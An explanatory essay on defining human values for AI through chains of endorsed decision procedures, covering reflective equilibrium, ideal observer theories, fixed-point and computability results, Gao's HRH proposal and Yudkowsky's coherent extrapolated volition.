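# Defining human values through a chain of endorsed decision procedures

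## Why define values through a chain of endorsed procedures

An endorsement chain is a proposed way of defining human values precisely enough for a powerful AI system to act on them. It begins with some way of reaching judgments, such as a careful person with a month to think, and asks that person what way of reaching judgments should replace theirs. The same question then goes to each replacement in turn. Whatever the chain eventually concludes about values would serve as their definition. This indirect method is appealing because simply writing the values down fails.

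### The specification problem

Engineers usually build an AI agent to pursue a stated goal. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a numerical reward, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes such agents as rational in the narrow sense that they are efficient at reaching explicitly specified goals. This efficiency does not correct a badly stated goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips, which would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people.

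Humans produce milder versions of the same failure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that when institutions judge researchers by the number of papers they publish, researchers produce more papers of lower average quality, because they publish partial and redundant results that they would otherwise have combined into one solid paper.

A designer might try to avoid this by writing the goal out in full as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how good it is. The main obstacle is that nobody has a short formula for what people care about, and people are often unsure what they care about until a case forces them to think. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a different reason, calling a complete utility function impossible because no physical computer could list and evaluate all the possibilities. But a utility function doesn't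 have to be a table. A short formula, such as "count the paperclips", can score endlessly many outcomes.

Aligning AI systems to present opinion would be dangerous even if we recorded that opinion perfectly. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, a survey study of what people would want AI systems aligned to, warns that "locking in" current human values could be a moral catastrophe. In much of the world, an accurate record of respectable opinion in 1700 would have permitted slavery. A usable definition therefore has to allow values to improve, so it needs some account of what makes a new value better than the one it replaces. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) finds this account missing from approaches that represent values as preferences or as written text.

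### Describing a process instead of a goal

One family of responses is indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry defines as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The designer describes a process for determining the goal and leaves the AI to work out the result. Coherent extrapolated volition, an early proposal of this kind, defines the goal as what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed (*Positive Alignment*, 2026). In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it was an adequate solution.

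An endorsement chain belongs to this family, and an everyday case can introduce its parts. *Constructivism and Wise Judgment* (Tiberius, 2012) opens its account of wisdom with practical problems, including a relative who asks for money and has a history of gambling or drinking it away. Suppose Ruth gets this request from her brother by phone on a Sunday night.

A *decision procedure* is any way of reaching judgments that specifies who or what judges, with which information and under which rules. It can be Ruth deciding alone that night, still annoyed, or Ruth deciding after a week of thought. It can also be a vote among the siblings, a written rule such as "never lend more than you can afford to lose", or a computer program.

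Ruth can ask whether to lend the money, and she can also ask who should decide and how. She may well know the answer to the second question while having no idea about the first. Suppose she concludes that she should decide on Friday, together with her sister, after seeing her brother's bank statements. This conclusion is an *endorsement*, which is a procedure's considered answer that a given procedure should be used. The procedure she picks is the *successor* to the current one, Ruth on Sunday night. She could also have endorsed her current procedure because the question was easy enough to settle by phone. A chain stops changing once it reaches a procedure that endorses itself.

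Tiberius rejects the shortcut of finding out what wise people value and writing that down, without the judge. One can say that wise people care about the happiness of others, but that is far too coarse to tell Ruth anything about her brother. Making it more precise requires some prior view of what wise judgment consists in, which is a smaller version of the original specification problem.

### Why ask more than once

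On Sunday, Ruth does not know enough to name the ideal judge. She does not know whether paying a gambler's creditor directly works better than giving the gambler cash, so she cannot tell a good adviser on gambling from a confident but poor one. She also does not know that her sister has been lending him money for years. By Friday the bank statements have shown the loans, and the sister clearly wants her own money back. The Friday procedure therefore endorses a different successor: Ruth and a debt counsellor, without the sister. Ruth could not sensibly have chosen this on Sunday, when she trusted her sister most and did not know about the loans.

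The general argument for iterating is similar. A judge cannot assess what it does not yet understand, including the merits of a vastly better judge. It may still be able to recognise a *slightly* better judge, such as the same person with more time, more facts and less to gain. If every version can do this, a long series of small replacements could produce a judge that the first one was not competent to choose directly. The argument depends heavily on that condition, because the ability to recognise a better judge has to survive every replacement.

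*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, gives some support to the idea that people have this ability at all. Rawls hoped to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying the verdicts of competent moral judges. He picked the judges by their traits, because he wanted to count their agreement as evidence for a principle, and picking them by their verdicts or principles would have made the argument circular. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, weighs reasons on both sides, reconsiders when new evidence turns up, tries to allow for her own biases, and can imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. Rawls argued that experience shows such traits help people come to know things. He added that people already select judges on this basis, because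 they want someone with these traits to decide a case when their own interests are involved.

Rawls also put conditions on the circumstances of a judgment. The judge must not stand to gain by the decision or fear punishment for it, and must have investigated the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. Dropping the sister from the panel applies his rule about personal gain, and Ruth can apply it before she has any view on the loan. The argument for iterating requires rules like this, which let someone recognize a better judge without first knowing the right answer.

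Rawls conceded that his tests are vague and leave borderline cases. He designed them for ordinary people judging real conflicts, preferably ones likely to arise in everyday life, and he excluded hypothetical cases. An endorsement chain could move beyond those conditions within a few steps. If a later procedure relies on a committee that deliberates for a century, or on a program unlike any human adviser, nobody has experience of which traits make such a judge reliable.

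Everyday advice-seeking partly supports this approach. Tiberius suspects that most people can name a few others whose advice they would seek, see the limits of each, and consult several so that one adviser's bias offsets another's. She also explains that a wise person's answer should count for someone less wise because it represents what the less wise person's own judgment would be if it improved in ways that person regards as improvements. This supports a single step well, since Ruth approves of the Friday panel and so has a reason to accept its verdict. After a thousand steps, each version has approved of the next, but Ruth may find the last one alien and its reasons unintelligible. Approval at each step does not automatically amount to Ruth's approval of the last version, so anyone who defends the chain as a definition of *Ruth's* values has to explain why the authority carries over.

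### Reflective equilibrium

The idea that judgments and the standards for judging can correct each other is older than these proposals for AI. Nelson Goodman applied it to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that people test rules of inference against the particular inferences they accept, and give up inferences that break rules they are unwilling to abandon. Rawls (1999) applies the idea to justice in the revised edition of his 1971 book, *A Theory of Justice*, and cites Goodman for the parallel. A person may be sure that religious intolerance is unjust but unsure how a society should distribute wealth. She looks for principles that fit her firm convictions and guide her on the doubtful matters. When a principle and a conviction conflict, she can revise either, and she goes back and forth until they agree. Rawls called the resulting state *reflective equilibrium* and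 warned that it is "not necessarily stable", since a new case or argument can upset it.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person's judgments may change during reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry distinguishes a narrow form of the method, in which principles must fit her initial judgments with only small corrections, from a wide form, in which any of her judgments may give way. In the wide form she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories such as those of psychology and personal identity. On a radical reading, she may end up with a moral outlook discontinuous with her original one, as in a conversion to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives initially credible commitments a presumption in their favour, because beliefs can support each other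 simply because the believer has ignored whatever would count against them. An endorsement chain faces the same choice about how much to preserve. Later versions cannot correct the first version's mistakes if they stay too close to it, but if they don't depend on it at all, it is hard to see why the result is a definition of human values in particular.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

A different tradition defines the right answer as the answer an ideal judge would give. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, names David Hume and Adam Smith as at least forerunners of this tradition, and a 1952 article by Roderick Firth as perhaps its best-known explicit defence. On this view an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it, and has no prior rightness for the observer to detect. According to a reference entry from the Swiss university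 EPFL, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine everything vividly (Firth's word is "omnipercipient"), is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. If the observer were also stipulated to know all the moral facts, the definition would be circular.

Other philosophers use an idealised judge to define what is good for one particular person. Loeb (1995) cites Richard Brandt, for whom a desire is rational if it would survive the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. Peter Railton gives the most careful version in his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", in a passage reproduced in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. He calls the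 result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual situation. Asking what A+ wants for himself would be useless, because the idealisation has changed him. A+ might not want a map because he knows every street, even if A is lost and badly needs one. Rosati (1995) calls such accounts "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

Critics of ideal observer theories object that limited people cannot know what an all-knowing being would approve of. Kawall answers that people can predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its point of view, just as someone can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. Anyone can tell, for example, that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture. He grants that in complex situations people will lack crucial knowledge and get some verdicts wrong. His reply also applies to AI, since a system could act on its best estimate of an ideal judge's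 verdict without anyone having to create that judge. But the reply is suited to everyday ethics, and a powerful AI that reshapes how people live would constantly face complex cases, where the distance between a person and an all-knowing observer is a serious practical problem. Using a series of intermediate judges is one way to try to address this problem.

### Letting each version revise the conditions

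Firth and Railton settle in advance what makes a judge ideal. Suppose Firth is wrong to require dispassionateness, because a dispassionate judge misses something important about grief. His definition has no way to correct the mistake, so another philosopher would have to write a new one. In an endorsement chain, the first version might be required to be dispassionate, notice what it misses as a result, and endorse a successor without that requirement. Versions can change any other condition in the same way, including how long a version thinks, what it may read and who else takes part.

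Reflective equilibrium is more like an endorsement chain, and its conditions can change. Rawls allows the deliberator to alter the conditions under which the parties in his theory choose principles of justice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that proponents of the method mostly refuse to set standards of justification in advance. But the same deliberator always decides whether her judgments and principles fit together, even if she changes her mind about everything. An endorsement chain can replace her with a panel, and later replace the panel with a program.

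That freedom can leave the decision to someone with a stake in it. Suppose Ruth's brother turns up on Friday and is charming, and the sisters conclude that he understands his own situation best and should settle the matter himself. He is now the successor. When asked who should decide about the loan, he endorses himself, and the chain stops. Rawls's rule against judges who stand to gain would have blocked this if nobody had been free to drop it.

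Using such a chain as a definition raises the question of whether it can be defined exactly. "Ruth and her sister on Friday" is exact enough for a family, but an AI would need to know which procedures a version may choose from, what counts as its considered answer, and what to conclude if the chain never settles. The chain may never settle, and *Positive Alignment* declines to assume that what is good for people extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

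A better-informed version in the chain may catch an error that an earlier one missed, as the Friday panel did with the sister's loans. But an error can also damage the ability that later versions would need to notice it. If each replacement had a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that no later version repaired, a chain of a hundred replacements would avoid such mistakes only about 37% of the time.

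## Writing the chain as a formal definition

An exact definition of an endorsement chain must state which procedures the chain may use, which successor each one picks, where the chain begins, and how to derive values from it.

### The endorsement map

Call the set of permitted procedures P. Each member of P is a complete description of a way of reaching judgments, so Ruth on Sunday night and Ruth on Sunday night with the bank statements in her hand count as two members. The *endorsement map*, E, takes each procedure X in P to the successor E(X) that X chooses. If D(0) is the seed, meaning the first procedure together with the conditions in which it runs, one equation generates the rest of the chain:

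D(n+1) = E(D(n))

So D(1) is the seed's choice, D(2) is D(1)'s choice, and so on.

The equation requires a procedure to give the same answer every time. But Ruth might choose one successor after a good night's sleep and a different one after a bad night. The designer can include her sleep in the description of the procedure, or can let E(X) be a probability distribution over possible successors, in which case the chain yields a distribution over possible values. E(X) also depends on X alone, so if D(5) is supposed to take D(2)'s mistakes into account, the notes about D(2) have to be part of D(5).

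P also needs a boundary. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991), an economic model of people who must decide how to decide, shows why. The agent in the model learns by performing computations, which are functions from possible states of the world to answers. If every such function counts as a computation, there are always more computations than states, so the states cannot capture all the agent's uncertainty about which computation to use. Lipman therefore limits how much information a single computation can draw on.

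An endorsement chain has a similar problem. There are more ways to sort the members of P into good and bad judges than there are members, so P cannot contain a separate judge for each way. Limiting P to computer programs, or to finite instructions in a fixed language, avoids the problem because a standard of judgment then counts only if somebody can write it down.

The readout rule, V, turns the chain into a statement of values. A procedure may give a firm answer to "Who should judge next?" but none to "What is valuable?", or the reverse. The simplest readout follows the chain until it reaches a *fixed point*, a procedure X with E(X) = X, and returns what X judges valuable.

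### Six procedures

Suppose A is a person with one day to work out what makes a human life go well. A day is too short to read the main arguments, so A names B, the same person with a month and a library. After the month, B has an answer but worries that she talked herself into it, so she names C, which is B plus a group of critics. C considers the alternatives, finds none it prefers, and names itself.

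Now suppose B makes a mistake. She reads that people who report high life satisfaction in surveys tend to have good health and close friends, and she concludes that the survey score measures everything worth having. She names D, a program that maximises the average score, as her successor. To choose its own successor, D ranks the candidates by the scores they would produce. A procedure that optimises for anything else would probably produce a slightly lower score, so D names itself.

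The last two procedures, F and G, are panels. F consists of the person's friends, who worry that they are partial and so name G, a panel of strangers. The strangers admit that they hardly know her, so they name F.

| Procedure | Description | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| A | A person with a day | B |
| B | The same person with a month and a library | C (D if B slips) |
| C | B plus critics | C |
| D | A program that maximises one survey score | D |
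| F | A panel of friends | G |
| G | A panel of strangers | F |

(A plain D is the program in the table, while D(n) is whichever procedure occupies place n in the chain.)

Starting from A, the chain runs A, B, C, C, C and so on. With the slip, it runs A, B, D, D, D. The slip changes only one entry in the table, and C and D are fixed points either way, so the equation E(X) = X gives no reason to prefer C. Using each procedure to judge the other does not settle the choice either, because C's critics would reject D for ignoring everything except a survey, and C would fail under D for producing lower scores. Stopping at D is a case of *false convergence*, in which a chain stops changing because an earlier step lost something of value.

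### Where a chain can go

A fixed point gives the cleanest definition, but that definition may be incomplete. C could conclude with confidence that no other procedure would do better, yet reach no conclusion about whether a short, intense life is better than a long, quiet one. The chain would then have settled without defining human values on that question.

With F and G, the chain has no last member. If a designer stops it after a fixed number of rounds, the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. A chain that starts from F gives the friends' values at round 1,000 and the strangers' at round 1,001. A more sensible readout takes only what every member of the cycle agrees on. This gives most of a definition if the panels differ only about how much privacy matters, but almost nothing if they differ about nearly everything. The members might also break the cycle themselves. If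 each panel's description includes the history of the chain, the friends can notice that the chain has returned to them and name a joint panel.

When P is finite and every procedure in it returns an answer, the chain must eventually repeat a procedure, and it then cycles through the same loop forever. A fixed point is a loop of length one. With the six procedures above, the first repeat occurs within six steps. The guarantee is much less useful for larger sets. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of at most 100 bits, and a chain that visited each of them once, at one per second, would take around 8 × 10^22 years to repeat.

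If P is infinite, the chain can keep changing forever. For example, A might name the same person with two days, who names the same person with three days, and so on. No version endorses itself, but the values may still stop changing. If every version from the fortieth onwards gives the same account of a good life, it is natural to let V return that account.

Extending this rule to answers that only approach a limit can make the definition badly wrong. Suppose version n gives future generations a share n/(n+1) of the total moral weight and leaves the rest to people alive today. The share goes from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and approaches 1. Every version gives some weight to the living, but a readout that took the limit would give them none, so it would define human values as something that no version in the chain ever accepted.

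The chain can also break because a version never answers, as when a committee deadlocks or a program runs forever. Then neither D(n+1) nor any later version exists. The obvious remedy is a deadline with a default successor, but the default has to be chosen carefully. If the default is to keep the current procedure, a deadlocked committee becomes a fixed point and gains final authority because it could not agree. If the default is to go back one version, that version will name the same committee again unless somebody tells it what happened.

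### Whether a chain settles

There is no general way to test in advance whether a chain of programs will settle, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

We can build a series of procedures from any program M. X(n) runs M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, X(n) outputs itself, and otherwise it outputs X(n+1). Each procedure finishes in finite time, but the chain starting at X(0) reaches a fixed point only if M eventually stops, and otherwise continues forever. A general test for whether chains reach a fixed point would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no test can do this for all programs.

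This result is about chains of programs in general. Anybody can still check the table above, and it may be possible to prove that some restricted family of procedures always settles. If a particular chain settles, running it for long enough will eventually reach a procedure that names itself, but no amount of running can show that an unsettled chain will stay unsettled.

The definition can be exact even if nobody can compute its result. "The values of the first fixed point, or no values if there is none" picks out one result for any given seed and map. An AI would have to act on a guess about that result, and the versions in the chain also have to guess. Lipman notes that, since no algorithm can identify the procedures that halt, a modeller should not assume that the agent can. B may be unable to tell whether her preferred successor will ever reply. She could insist on a successor with a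 built-in time limit, but this would exclude some procedures that would have given a better answer soon after the limit.

### Going past every finite round

A chain that is still changing after every finite number of rounds might settle after infinitely many. Lipman's model comes closest to working out this idea. In his example, an agent can take $100 or take an amount that depends on a hard calculation, such as nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could guess or compute the answer. One level up, it could also buy a book of algorithms to help choose a computation, and further levels continue in the same way. Each level contains all the options on the level below, plus new ways of choosing among them.

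Lipman shows that levels 1, 2, 3 and so on do not generally form a complete list. For example, a procedure could perform a computation from the first level, then a new one from the second, then a new one from the third, without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, so the list has to continue past all of them. The later levels are numbered with transfinite ordinals, which continue the count after all the whole numbers. Lipman proves that if the construction goes far enough along these ordinals, it stops producing anything new.

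This helps less with endorsement chains than one might hope. Lipman's levels only grow, but an endorsement chain replaces each procedure with the next, so F and G can alternate for any number of rounds. After infinitely many rounds, there is no immediately preceding version to name the next one. A designer would have to decide who judges at that point, perhaps a panel that reads everything so far, and no version in the chain would have endorsed that panel.

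Lipman also acknowledges that a fixed point guarantees little in his model. The agent picks what seems best once the model includes every way of thinking further, but the agent's perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate".

### Self-endorsement is cheap

A procedure that always names itself as the next judge is a fixed point, even if it has no view about values and cannot compare judges. A program can do this as easily as a person can, since it can reconstruct its own text and return it as the answer.

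Forbidding procedures to name themselves and requiring each round to rewrite the program would not rule such procedures out. This follows from a theorem by the logician Hartley Rogers about *total computable maps* on programs. A total computable map is a rule that a program can carry out and that returns a program for every program it receives. For any such map f, there is a program p that behaves the same as f(p). Given the same input, both produce the same output or both run for ever.

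To prove this, we define a program h(x) for each program x. The program h(x) first runs x on x's own text and, if this produces a program, runs that program on the input to h(x). We can write h(x) down even if x never stops, because h(x) only contains the instruction to run x. Let q be a program that takes any x and computes f(h(x)). When h(q) runs, it first runs q on q, which produces f(h(q)), and then runs the result on its input. So h(q) behaves exactly like f(h(q)), and p = h(q) is the program we were looking for.

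The endorsement map is not total if some programs never return an answer, but adding a deadline and a default successor makes it total. The theorem then applies, so whatever rule the designer chooses for revising programs, some program will behave the same after revision as it did before.

That program may be useless. Take a rule that replaces each program with one that gives the old program's answer plus one. No number is equal to itself plus one, so a program that is supposed to output a number can survive this rule unchanged only by never answering. The theorem also gives no assurance that a chain from a particular seed will ever arrive at a fixed point. (Proving that a successor can be trusted is a separate and harder problem, where a result called Löb's theorem gets in the way.)

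So a procedure's endorsement of itself is, alone, almost no evidence about whether it is a good judge. One might still hope that the endorsement is some evidence when the procedure has seriously compared itself with its rivals.

### Methods that recommend themselves

The philosopher David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) studies this kind of comparison. An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. Since a method can estimate any quantity, it can estimate the accuracy of various methods, including its own. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compares inductive methods to consumer magazines that rank one another, where a reader must pick a magazine to trust before she can look up which is best.

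Lewis agrees that immodesty is easy to come by. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". But he thinks lacking immodesty is a defect. Someone who trusts a method that rates a rival more highly should take its advice and switch. If the rival recommends another method, they should switch again, and so on until they reach an immodest one. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust, but Lewis says it is not sufficient.

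This is an endorsement chain with accuracy as the only standard, and Lewis's mathematics makes it possible to follow one in detail. He considers a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, called the lambda-methods, which predict what kind of thing will turn up next. If a sample of s things contains s(i) of kind i, and there are k kinds, the method gives the next thing this probability of being kind i:

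(s(i) + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ measures caution. If balls can be red or blue and the first one is red, the method with λ = 2 gives the next ball a two-thirds probability of being red, while the method with λ = 0 gives it a probability of 1.

Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates and proved that, for any given sample, exactly one lambda-method is immodest, so self-endorsement picks out a unique method. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that method is λ = 0, which assigns certainty on little or no evidence.

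By his formula, with no evidence and a universe of N things, the method with parameter λ recommends the one with parameter (N − 1)λ/(N + λ), which is always smaller. For example, with N = 16 and two kinds of thing, someone who starts at λ = 2 switches to about 1.67, then 1.42, then 1.22, and reaches about 0.03 after fifty switches. The probability they assign to two unseen things being of the same kind rises from 67% to nearly 99%, although they have learned nothing in between and the method they trusted at the time recommended each switch.

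Lewis concluded that something was wrong with either the measure of accuracy or the family of methods, and he preferred to blame the measure. If estimates of accuracy leave out circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out, every lambda-method turns out to be immodest. By a method's own probabilities, its average estimate is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, so no other method has a higher expected accuracy. A chain under this revised measure therefore stops at its seed, even if another method would do better. Under the original measure, every cautious seed drifts towards the same absurd method. The designer chooses the measure before the chain begins, and that choice determines whether the chain keeps a cautious seed or replaces it.

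### Humans Reflecting on HRH

In July 2022, the AI researcher Leo Gao proposed a chain that lets humans revise almost everything, including the standard of comparison. The proposal, Humans Reflecting on HRH, is part of *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a series of posts that Gao describes as rough and in progress. The name contains its own abbreviation because the humans reflect on the process they are part of.

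Each round receives information from the real world and the utility function from the previous round. A human deliberates for a while, then produces an improved utility function and an improved reflection process for the next round. The human may run experiments, consult a computer or build aligned AI systems to help. In the notation above, each round turns the pair U(n), D(n) into U(n+1), D(n+1).

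Gao can formally define a process that rewrites itself because the outer loop never changes. In each round, a fixed interpreter runs a program on some input and passes the resulting program to the next round. A version of the process can mostly get around this arrangement by naming a program that runs a different one inside itself.

Gao claims that HRH is the best achievable reflection process "up to constant factors". If you came up with a better process, the version of you inside HRH would come up with it too and use it for the next round. The same goes for a better person to put in charge, better starting conditions or better protection against noise. This holds for any improvement we can think of, because we think of it using our current way of reflecting, which is what HRH starts with.

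The argument assumes that the person inside has at least as much time and information as the person outside. This may be false in an early round if the conditions are poor, though it is the easiest assumption to fix. The argument also assumes that a better process will look better to whoever is judging at the time. On Sunday night, Ruth would have turned down a panel without her sister because she would have thought it worse than one that included her sister.

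The most doubtful assumption is that people stay in the process long enough to have the good ideas they would have had outside it. In the slip in which B names D, B goes on reading outside the process, and in the second month she realises that survey scores leave out much of what she cares about. The version of her in HRH wouldn't think of this too, because by then she has already handed over to a program that will never produce the idea. The argument works only for improvements that people think of before a bad replacement takes over.

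Gao's argument establishes that HRH could turn into any process we can describe, but not that it would turn into the best one. That depends on the choices people make inside it.

The phrase "up to constant factors" makes the claim harder to assess. Computer scientists use it when they ignore fixed overheads, so that a program that always takes three times as long as the fastest one counts as equally good. The phrase would be fair if HRH merely spent a few extra rounds finding the best process. Ending at D is a different kind of loss, because extra running time can't make up for it. Gao doesn't give a measure of quality that the constant could multiply.

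Even if the claim were true, the best process available to us might not be a good one. Gao accepts this, and says that HRH isn't guaranteed to converge to human values and that nobody could actually build it. There might be better accounts of our values that humans would never think of, whatever help they had. If every human shared some blind spot, and so did every helper that humans would think to build, HRH would have it too and could still be the best process we had. The proposal has the more modest aim of resisting the claim that a process of reflection is too limited a form to capture what we would ultimately want. Showing that the form is flexible does much to answer that claim.

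One reader of the proposal objected that it assumes the output is a utility function, when people might decide on reflection that something else would be better. The designer could let each round choose its own form of output, but the AI at the end has to be able to use what it receives. Some rule for interpreting the output therefore has to stay outside the chain, where no version can replace it if it is poor. Another reader pointed out that a version may want to delegate to the past as well as the future, because it would have preferred an earlier decision to go differently. Another concern in the comments is that the reflection might oscillate forever, as F and G do. Nothing in HRH prevents this, since two versions can each sincerely regard the other as an improvement.

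Contact with the real world creates another problem, which Gao leaves open. If a version runs an experiment, its choice of successor depends on the result, so the same procedure could lead to different successors. E is then no longer a function of the procedure alone. Recording all the world's inputs in advance would make E a function again, but then a version could not run an experiment that nobody had foreseen.

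Gao also asks how to get useful answers before the process finishes, since an AI has to act in the meantime. An early utility function in the series may be a poor guide to the final one, particularly if the early rounds mostly improve the process and hardly change the values. Gao suggests using logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor might assign a 90% probability to the statement that the final utility function ranks one outcome above another, and revise that probability as the rounds proceed.

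Gao has no guarantee that these probabilities would converge on anything useful. One commenter added that an AI would in any case be acting on a prediction of our values, and that pursuing a prediction single-mindedly is dangerous because the AI will seek out the places where the prediction is wrong. The statements also assume that a final utility function exists. If the chain alternates between F and G, there is no final ranking for the probabilities to describe.

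## Choosing the first procedure and its conditions

The designer of an endorsement chain has to choose its first judge, how much time she has, what she can look up or compute, whom she can talk to, and who can influence her while she thinks. The designer must make these choices before any version in the chain exists that could object to them.

Most of these choices carry risks in both directions. If Ruth has only an hour, she may not notice that she needs longer, and so never ask for it. If she has a thousand years alone, she may stop caring about her brother or anyone else. A computer that searches for the strongest arguments would help her until it found one that persuades everybody who reads it, whether or not it is sound. Friends can catch her mistakes but can also pressure her.

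Even her mood might affect the result. *Morality Isn’t Logical* suggests that considering the same moral arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, may not lead to similar conclusions. Someone thinking about fairness may just be taking "a random walk" from one conclusion to the next. If so, the order in which she reads her books could change how the chain eventually defines human values.

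In two early proposals for AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky described what a good seed should do without specifying a mechanism, while Paul Christiano specified a mechanism and left nearly everything else to the person inside it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Taking box A is Fred's decision. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

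This case is easy because the Fred who knows about the diamond is almost the same as the real Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what program Fred would want an AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would probably write different programs. Still, some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what either is.

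Yudkowsky uses the word *dynamic* for the process that works out Fred's volition from facts about his mind. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a dynamic for all of humanity that acts where people's volitions agree. It is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". He includes the last condition because people who made all their decisions alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from people who had each other's company.

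The condition about who people wish they were matters when someone's desires conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition.

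Yudkowsky uses a further clause to explain why the AI should reduce Fred's hatred, rather than his scruples, before consulting him. The clause requires the dynamic to extrapolate people as they wish it to. Before determining what Fred wants, the dynamic therefore determines which of his desires he wants it to count, and he wants it to leave out the hatred. Yudkowsky treats this as a consistency requirement on the dynamic.

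Consistency alone would not decide between the two Freds, because a Fred who treasured his hatred would want the dynamic to count it and would be just as consistent as the gentler Fred. The reason to favour the gentler Fred is that the actual Fred already hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The clause therefore gives people's present wishes about themselves a good deal of power over their other wishes.

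### Replacing the initial dynamic

Yudkowsky wants programmers to write a dynamic good enough to determine what people would want in its place, but he doesn't expect them to get it exactly right. That could be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, a legislative procedure or an orderly shutdown. He therefore calls CEV an *initial dynamic*. In the notation of endorsement chains, CEV is D(0), and its main purpose is to choose D(1).

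He warns that this can't start from nothing, since finding an excellent dynamic requires one that already works well enough to answer extremely complex questions. He doesn't say how well it must work. A seed could also have sensible views on other matters but be bad at judging successors. The person who handed over to a survey-maximising program may have been right about friendship and health, but she misjudged her successor.

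Yudkowsky first proposed rules that made the dynamic's influence depend on how strongly people agreed, which often meant a compromise. Within two days, he noticed that a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove if people have to compromise about removing it, and he took the rules out of the seed. He allowed that they might return if they didn't get in the way of better ones.

Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests testing any condition in a seed by asking how a later version would remove it if it turned out to be a mistake. But some conditions, such as the rule against interested judges, are useful only if they are hard to remove. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky adds that if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. A version that is confident but wrong would not trigger this safeguard.

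### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he admits are ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability. Your volition about bananas has spread if you have a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't.

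*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it completely incomprehensible.

All three weaken the influence of a wish, but they weaken a demand for action much faster than a warning. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

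The measures detect some failures of endorsement chains and miss others. The panel of friends and the panel of strangers, which each name the other, are badly muddled. A chain whose ending depends on the weather has spread. The survey-maximising program is harder to detect. It is a short distance from the person who chose it, because she would agree with her own choice, but it may be much further from the person she was a month earlier. A designer who relies on distance should therefore measure it from the seed as well as from the latest version.

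The measures have no units, so a programmer would also have to decide how much distance outweighs a given amount of agreement. Yudkowsky argues that a human helping a friend should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good".

### Christiano's definition

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended theories of ideal preference as a promising basis for machine ethics. An AI that needs an exact goal can't use such a theory until someone specifies what the idealisation consists of. Yudkowsky had called the idealisation "something complicated" and expected programmers would have to teach it to an AI.

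Christiano offered an exact version the same year. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes it as a mathematical model of one human brain, together with an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The utility function U is whatever the brain comes up with.

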